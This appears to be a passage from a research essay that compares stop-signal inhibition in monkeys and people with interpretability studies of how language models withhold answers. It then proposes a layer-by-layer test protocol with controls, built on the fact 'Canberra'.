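*In search for the invisible* (2025) modeled stopping with a recurrent network fitted to recordings from monkeys' dorsal premotor cortex, an area behind the prefrontal cortex that helps plan movements. The network's state before the go signal explained some of the variation in reaction times and affected the network's response to a stop signal. Whether a stop succeeds may therefore depend partly on how ready the animal was to move before the go signal.

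An internal representation of an action also doesn't prove that the action had started. *Ventral premotor neurons encoding representations of action during self and others' inaction* reports that most of the neurons recorded in one part of monkeys' premotor cortex stayed silent when the monkey refrained from grasping an object, but that others fired both when it grasped the object and when it refrained. These other neurons may represent the action the monkey is withholding, without any grasp having started.

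### Does the prefrontal cortex stop actions or detect signals?

A stop signal is rare and important, so brain activity after it could reflect the effort of noticing and interpreting the signal rather than stopping. Chatham, Claus and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Control Reflects Context Monitoring, Not Motoric Stopping, in Response Inhibition*, designed a "double go" task to separate these explanations. It used the same images and timing as their stop-signal task, but the extra signal told people to press the key a second time, so both tasks required watching for the signal but only the stop-signal task required stopping.

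If the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which includes the inferior frontal gyrus, specialises in stopping, it should respond more to stop signals than to double-go signals. In brain scans, it responded more to double-go signals, as did the subthalamic nucleus, which is part of the brake in the models. A brain wave that researchers had linked to stopping was also larger in the double-go task.

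The patterns of prefrontal activity were also similar in the two tasks. Chatham and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise trials with a signal in the double-go task, then applied it to the stop task. It identified stop-signal trials with 92% to 97% accuracy from prefrontal activity, but with only 59% accuracy from activity in the motor cortex, where the two tasks should differ.

These results are good evidence that much of the activity isn't specific to stopping, but the control condition has weaknesses. Pressing a key a second time has its own demands, which could explain some of the extra activity. People also slowed their first press when the double-go signal appeared, which suggests that the signal briefly interrupted them. Chatham and colleagues repeated their analyses without the slowed trials and got the same main results.

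Chatham and colleagues also found that people who detected the double-go signal quickly tended to have short stop-signal reaction times (a correlation of 0.42). People whose responses slowed for longer did not have longer stop-signal reaction times. Chatham and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the standard measure mainly reflects detection. The 2026 critique suggests that detection speed and stop-signal reaction time may instead both partly reflect how quickly each person sees and moves.

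Kemp and colleagues compared stop signals with signals that participants had to ignore, so neither kind required an additional press. They measured blood oxygen in the cortex with near-infrared light. The pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare actions, was more active after stop signals than after signals to ignore. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus did not differ significantly between the two signals on either side of the brain. This fits the idea that the inferior frontal gyrus responds to unexpected signals in general, while the pre-supplementary motor area helps to cancel the action.

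The evidence for this division is modest. The difference in the pre-supplementary motor area was small compared with the variation between trials, and the lack of a significant difference in the inferior frontal gyrus doesn't show that it responds equally to both signals. Blood oxygen also changes seconds after neural activity does, so neither this method nor the scans in Chatham's study can show whether activity began before the movement stopped, as one of Schall's criteria requires.

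Wiecki and Frank propose an account that could reconcile the two views: the inferior frontal gyrus detects important events, and this detection triggers a general pause whether or not the task requires one. That would explain why people slow down in the double-go task and why signals they should ignore can interrupt a movement. The area would then contribute to stopping without being specialised for it. Chatham and colleagues don't rule out a prefrontal role in stopping, and claim only that their results don't require one.

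### Stopping a memory

Someone who refuses to say a name may recall it and keep quiet, or may stop it from coming to mind. The stop-signal task resembles the first case, because the response is already under way. Knowledge can also be withheld in the second way, which is closer to stopping memory retrieval.

Researchers often study retrieval stopping with pairs of words. Participants learn the pairs, then see the first word of some pairs and try to keep the second out of mind. To account for ordinary forgetting, researchers later compare participants' recall of these second words with their recall of second words from pairs they learned but didn't see again before the test.

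The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge summarises a 2025 review led by Michael Anderson, who works there. Anderson and his colleagues argue that the right prefrontal cortex is central to stopping unwanted memories, much as it is to stopping actions. It acts on the hippocampus, which is essential for recalling events. People whose hippocampus contains more GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons, are better at forgetting thoughts they want to avoid. People who practised suppressing thoughts later remembered less of the unwanted content and felt less distressed when reminded of it.

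The link between GABA and forgetting is a correlation, so it doesn't show that GABA causes the difference in forgetting. The dispute over signal detection also applies to the comparison with stopping movements. People have to notice and interpret a reminder of an unwanted memory, and right prefrontal activity could reflect that effort. Chatham and colleagues left this question open and called for studies that directly compare monitoring with memory stopping.

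Researchers also find it harder to show that a memory had started to return. A cancelled key press may leave a burst of activity in a finger muscle, but a memory stopped early has no such outward sign. If the person later fails to recall it, the memory itself may have weakened, the reminder may have become less effective, or the person may have stopped searching for the word.

Repeatedly trying to suppress a memory can make it harder to recall later, whereas someone who cancels a key press can make the same movement on the next trial.

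## Tests for suppressed knowledge modelled on the stop-signal task

Researchers have given language models text versions of several psychological tests of inhibition and have interrupted models partway through their reasoning. But no published study appears to have run a full stop-signal task on a language model while measuring its internal states. Such a study could test whether a model that withholds an answer had started to form it, just as muscle recordings can show that a person started a movement before cancelling it.

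### Inhibition tests on language models

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In the go/no-go task, participants respond to one colour and do nothing when they see another (the no-go trials). People wrongly responded on 21.4% of the no-go trials and the models on 25.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters never made this mistake.

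That doesn't mean the large models are good at cancelling responses. People have to react quickly, but the text version has no time limit. The model reads the colour's name and writes either PRESS or WITHHOLD, so holding back is also a written response. The colour is given from the start, so a model can choose WITHHOLD without first starting to choose PRESS.

The panel as a whole did badly on the Stroop task, in which participants name a colour and ignore a word that may name a different one. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. In most of their errors on conflicting trials, the models gave the word instead of the colour. The nine largest models were much closer to people. Conflict raised their error rate by about 4 percentage points more than it raised people's, and this difference could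 be due to chance.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found similar interference in six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In their version of the flanker task, the model responds to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response, but only 40% to 60% when they called for the other one. The right response was also less probable on conflicting trials that the models got right. The researchers note that the models may simply have had trouble finding the middle letter.

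These errors suggest that the model suppressed a competing response too little, not that it suppressed the right one. Correct answers are no easier to interpret, because a model that writes WITHHOLD may have favoured PRESS until its last few layers or may never have favoured it. The text is the same in both cases, so behaviour alone can't show that the model cancelled PRESS.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

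Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so a signal can arrive while they work. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted several open models at points between 10% and 90% of the way through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. The position of the interruption corresponds to the stop-signal delay.

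When the researchers ended the reasoning early on hard problems, the models often continued it inside the answer, making the answer up to ten times as long as usual. When they asked the models to hurry, some stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

In another condition, the interruption corrected a detail of the problem. Late corrections reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60%. The models' output often expressed doubt about the correction and continued with the original problem. On the easier mathematics problems, adding a sentence confirming the correction, written as if by the model, fixed this.

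People also find it harder to respond to late stop signals, but that is because little time remains before the key press. A reasoning model can write as much as it needs after a correction, but its context already contains a long argument based on the old problem. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask the models to withhold an answer, and they measured only what the models wrote.

### The nearest measurements from inside a model

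The closest existing counterpart to a partial response comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the study of single-word bans in Qwen2.5-7B. It first measured how likely the model was to give each word without a ban. For words that were at least 80% likely, a successful ban reduced the final probability from an average of 93% to 22%. Under the logit lens, the banned word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell over the last few layers when the ban succeeded. When the ban failed, the probability kept rising and reached 86%.

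Direct logit attribution gives only modest support for active suppression, even though a rise followed by a fall is what a cancelled answer should look like. In the last layer, attention lowered the banned word's logit by 1.2 when the model obeyed and by 0.8 when it didn't, while the MLP raised it by 9.7 when the model obeyed and by 12.4 when it didn't. Most of the difference in that layer therefore came from the MLP promoting the word less rather than from attention suppressing it more.

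The study also found that stronger answers were more likely to escape the ban, as the race model would predict. The language model produced the banned word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. Similarly, people's fastest responses are the most likely to escape cancellation. But among words that were about equally likely without the ban, those the model later produced and those it did not had risen almost identically in the unbanned run, so the difference must have arisen in how the model handled the ban.

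*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared matched runs in which the same model either answered a two-option question or followed an instruction to withhold the answer and write REFUSE. In the withholding runs, the model never gave the answer, yet a linear probe identified the right option every time. When the researchers copied the model's state at the last token from the answering run into the withholding run, the right option scored higher than the wrong one at every layer they tested from 16 to 26.

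The copying result is weaker evidence than the probe, because the copied state may itself have contained the answer. Copying in the opposite direction produced no refusals and left the right option ahead 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to restore suppression. But a model guessing between two options would also score 50%, so the copied state may have removed the right option's advantage without making the model refuse.

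The control conditions are useful for designing a stop-signal test. When the model was told to give the wrong letter, copying states between runs worked in both directions. When it was told to write C, PASS, NONE or SKIP, states from the answering run restored the right answer every time, so this effect isn't specific to refusal. At layer 16, copying only a single head's output, the attention output or the MLP output had no effect in either direction. A search for one component that suppresses the answer could therefore fail even if the model does suppress it.

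A word's representation can also weaken without any component suppressing it, as seems to have happened with "orange" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar weakening in the final layer of Claude Opus 4.1 and suggests that the signal for the next token may have overwhelmed the word's representation.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, shows why a test should report the logits of the answer and its rivals separately. The study adapted the Stroop task by giving familiar words new meanings. For example, a prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a related word, so that "hospital" competes with "forest". A neutral version replaced "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class". In all 11 models, the new meaning's average lead over the familiar associate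 was smaller when the prompt redefined a word like "doctor" than in the neutral version.

In five small models, Wang tried to restore this lead on prompts that gave words their opposite meanings. Copying internal states from the neutral version of the same prompt restored almost all of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the copying lowered the familiar word's logit by 3.7, while the right word's logit barely changed. When one of the copied states came from a different prompt, the familiar word's logit fell by 6.0, but the right word's fell by 8.0. Someone tracking only the familiar word would have concluded that the mismatched copy worked better.

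### How the task maps onto a transformer

The stop-signal task has a rough counterpart in a language model, but every part of the comparison breaks down somewhere:

| Stop-signal task | Counterpart in a language model | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Go signal | A question the model can answer | The model can't answer faster or slower, because every token passes through every layer |
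| Stop signal | An instruction, or a symbol that stands for one | The model has to interpret it as text |
| Delay | The number of tokens between question and signal, or the first layer that can read the signal | Neither is a length of time |
| No key press | Another output, such as "pass" | The other output has to outscore the answer |
| Partial response | A rise and fall in the answer's score across the layers | The score can fall without anything cancelling the answer |
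| Variation between trials | Different wordings of the question | The same prompt produces the same internal states every time |

When researchers sample several outputs from one prompt, the internal states behind the first token are the same for every sample. A withheld answer and a failure to withhold it can therefore come from identical states, so researchers have to classify whole prompts, for example by the model's most likely output.

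#### Delay as a position in the text

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used distance in text in a similar way in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They told nine models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. They report that longer or related text made the models more likely to say the word. More text after an instruction may therefore make a model less likely to follow it, whereas people find it easier to stop when they have more time after the stop signal.

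Their neutral prompts left out the ban and so didn't name the word, which means the comparison can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of mentioning the word. They found the attention heads that most suppressed the word in layers 8 to 13 and those that most promoted it in layers 12 to 17, which is a good reason to measure every layer and not just the last few.

#### Delay as a layer

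Researchers could instead control the layer at which the stop signal begins to affect the answer. Replacing the model's state at the last token isn't enough to do this. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, swapping in the state from a run without the ban had no effect in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could read the ban again from other tokens.

A better method would be to block every later token from attending to the signal until a chosen layer. If the chosen layer is 20, the first 19 layers process the rest of the prompt without the signal. Cheang and colleagues used a similar technique to block attention to the subject of a question. Blocking attention can disturb the network in other ways, so experimenters should also apply the same block to a meaningless symbol as a control.

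#### An identical starting point

In the transformers discussed here, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a stop signal that comes after the question can't change the internal states at the question's tokens. If a probe finds the answer in those states on a go trial, it will also find it on the matching stop trial. With people, the race model can only assume that the go process is the same on both kinds of trial, but in these transformers it is guaranteed to be the same until the signal appears.

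### A protocol built on one fact

The following proposed design appears to be untested. It uses a model that reliably answers "Canberra" to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and represents "Canberra" as a single token. The researchers would write several hundred versions of the question and later repeat the experiment with other facts.

Each prompt would begin with the same rules, which give meanings to three symbols. The question would follow, and then the start of the model's reply, such as "The answer to the question that you have just asked me is", so that the next token is the answer. A symbol could appear early, halfway through or late in the start of the reply, without changing the distance from the question to the answer. A late symbol corresponds to a long delay in the stop-signal task because it leaves few tokens before the answer.

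| Trial | What the symbol means | Correct output | What the trial controls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | There is no symbol | Canberra | Whether the model knows the fact |
| Stop | Withhold the answer | pass | |
| Different answer | Name the largest city instead | Sydney | Switching to another output |
| Ignore | Nothing | Canberra | Reading an extra symbol |

The symbols avoid a problem with ordinary bans, which have to name the word they forbid. The researchers should also swap the symbols' meanings between prompts, so that no result depends on a particular symbol.

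The "different answer" trial resembles Liu and colleagues' wrong-letter condition. It only partly matches the double-go task, in which Chatham and colleagues asked people to repeat a key press, because the model still has to abandon "Canberra". Another symbol could therefore mean "give the answer twice". The model would have to notice and obey it but could keep its original answer.

Stop signals are rare in tests on people, but they don't need to be in tests on a model that receives each prompt separately, because it has no memory of earlier trials. Their frequency would matter only if researchers ran many trials in one conversation.

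The main measurement is the answer's score at each layer, taken at the position just before the answer:

score = logit of "Canberra" − average logit of 20 other capitals

Comparing "Canberra" with other capitals cancels out changes that affect all of them equally, such as a general shift away from naming cities. On stop trials where the model successfully says "pass", the counterpart of a partial response is then

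partial response = (highest score − final score on the stop trial) − (the same difference on the matching go trial)

The second term matters because the score may also fall in the last layers when the model answers normally. The researchers should report the logits for "pass" and "Sydney" separately.

### What each explanation predicts

Each of the four explanations for a missing answer predicts a different set of results on successful stop trials:

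| Explanation | Probe | Score by layer | Attention heads | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never computed | Finds no answer at any position | Stays near zero | Heads that normally carry the answer find nothing to carry | No removal restores the answer |
| Not carried | Finds the answer at the question but not at the output position | Stays near zero | Heads that carry the answer on go trials attend elsewhere | Restoring their usual attention restores the answer |
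| Pushed down | Finds the answer at the output position in middle layers | Rises, then falls | Heads carry the answer normally, but later components oppose it | Removing those components raises the answer's own score |
| Outscored | Finds the answer at the output position up to the end | Rises and stays high | Some heads read the symbol and promote "pass" | Removing those heads lowers "pass" but not the answer |

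A "not carried" result counts as suppression only if something diverted the attention heads, as refusal features did in Claude 3.5 Haiku under harm pressure. To show this, the researchers would have to find the part of the internal state that changed where the heads attended and show that removing it restores the answer.

The "never computed" explanation is possible even though the model knows the fact, as it was for the models trained to keep a secret word. But if a probe finds "Canberra" at the question's tokens on go trials, that rules out this explanation for the matching stop trials, because the states at those tokens are identical.

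Ramnauth and Scassellati compared a ban on a concept with a ban on something else and found no reliable difference in average attention to the concept. Researchers running a stop-signal test would therefore have to examine attention heads individually and compare stop trials with ignore trials.

#### Illustrative scores

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the score might develop in a model with 32 layers:

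| Layer | Go trial | Stop trial: pushed down | Stop trial: outscored | Stop trial: not carried or never computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 28 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 32 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| "pass" at layer 32, on the same scale | −2 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

On all three kinds of stop trial, the final logit for "pass" is 5 higher than the one for "Canberra", which makes "pass" about 148 times as likely. Anyone who can see all the output logits would recognise the "outscored" case, because "Canberra" still leads the other capitals by 9. The other two columns end with the same numbers and differ only in the earlier layers. The partial response is 6 in the "pushed down" column and zero in the others.

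Suppose direct logit attribution identifies two late heads that lower the score for "Canberra" by 4 and 2 in the "pushed down" case. Removing the stronger head might raise the final score only from 0 to 1 because of self-repair: the other head now lowers it by 5 instead of 2. Removing both heads raises the score to 6, so the model answers "Canberra" if the score for "pass" stays at 5.

#### An illustrative stopping depth

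The version of the test that controls the layer could give a rough counterpart to the stop-signal reaction time. In another invented example, the model withholds "Canberra" on 98% of prompts when it can read the symbol from the first layer onwards, on 50% when it can read it only from layer 20, and on 3% when it can read it only from layer 28. In the 50% case, 13 layers can still use the symbol, so stopping typically takes about 13 layers.

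This depth would include the layers the model needs to interpret the symbol. If the model also switches to "Sydney" on half of the "different answer" trials when it can read the symbol from layer 20, most of the 13 layers are probably not specific to withholding. Chatham and colleagues made a similar argument about signal detection in people.

Researchers could report the layer at which half the attempts fail instead of estimating a depth. *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026) took a comparable approach with people, using the stop-signal delay itself as its main outcome.

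### Controls

One control is a model that never learned the fact. Practically every language model has been trained on text saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so this control needs an invented fact. Researchers could train two copies of a model on stories that differ only in the name of an imaginary country's capital, which is "Marble" for the first copy and "Lantern" for the second. Each copy then serves as a control for the other. Removing the suppressing components from the first copy should raise the score of "Marble" but not "Lantern". Newly trained facts may be stored differently from older ones, so the experiment should also include real facts.

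Removing the selected heads should raise the answer's score more than removing random sets of the same number of heads, drawn from the same layers and with outputs of similar size. To remove a head, researchers should replace its output with its average on ignore trials and hold the final LayerNorm divisor fixed.

**Joint ablation.** The researchers should remove heads in growing groups as well as individually, because self-repair can hide the effect of removing a single head, and Wang and colleagues needed about 35 components to account for a ban in *Forbidden Facts*. The researchers should choose the heads on half of the prompts and test them on the other half, since a search through a thousand heads will find some that seem to matter by chance.

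To check whether copied states merely supply the answer, the researchers could take the selected heads' outputs from a go trial about France and insert them into a stop trial about Australia. If the model then says "Canberra", the original outputs were probably suppressing that answer. If it says "Paris", the copied outputs supplied the answer.

The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* contained the same double rescaling in its logit lens as Ruscio and Thompson's early draft. Such an error could create a false late fall in the answer's score or hide a real one, so checking the lens against the model's real output is particularly important for this design.

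### Results that would count against suppression

Several results would make suppression an unlikely explanation for the withheld answer:

- The answer's score doesn't fall relative to the other capitals, and "pass" wins only because its own logit rises.
- The score falls by the same amount on go or ignore trials. The fall would then come from the model's normal processing or from the extra symbol.
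- All differences between logits shrink in the same proportion, which would suggest rescaling by entropy neurons.
- Removing the selected heads, even in large groups, raises the score no more than removing random ones.
- Removing them raises the score just as much in the copy that never learned the fact. The ablation would then be creating a preference for the answer, not revealing one.

If the score also falls on "different answer" trials, the model may still be suppressing "Canberra", but as part of changing its answer rather than withholding it. Failing to find suppressing heads would be weaker evidence than the results in the list, because MLPs or many small contributions could also lower the score.

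Even a clear positive result would show only that a model can suppress an answer when a prompt tells it to. To find out whether the same mechanism causes ordinary mistakes, researchers could remove the suppressing components already identified and test the model on questions without a stop signal. The most useful questions would be ones the model answers correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. If removing these components restored correct answers more often than removing random ones, without making the model worse at other questions, the mechanism would probably be suppressing knowledge even when no prompt calls for it.
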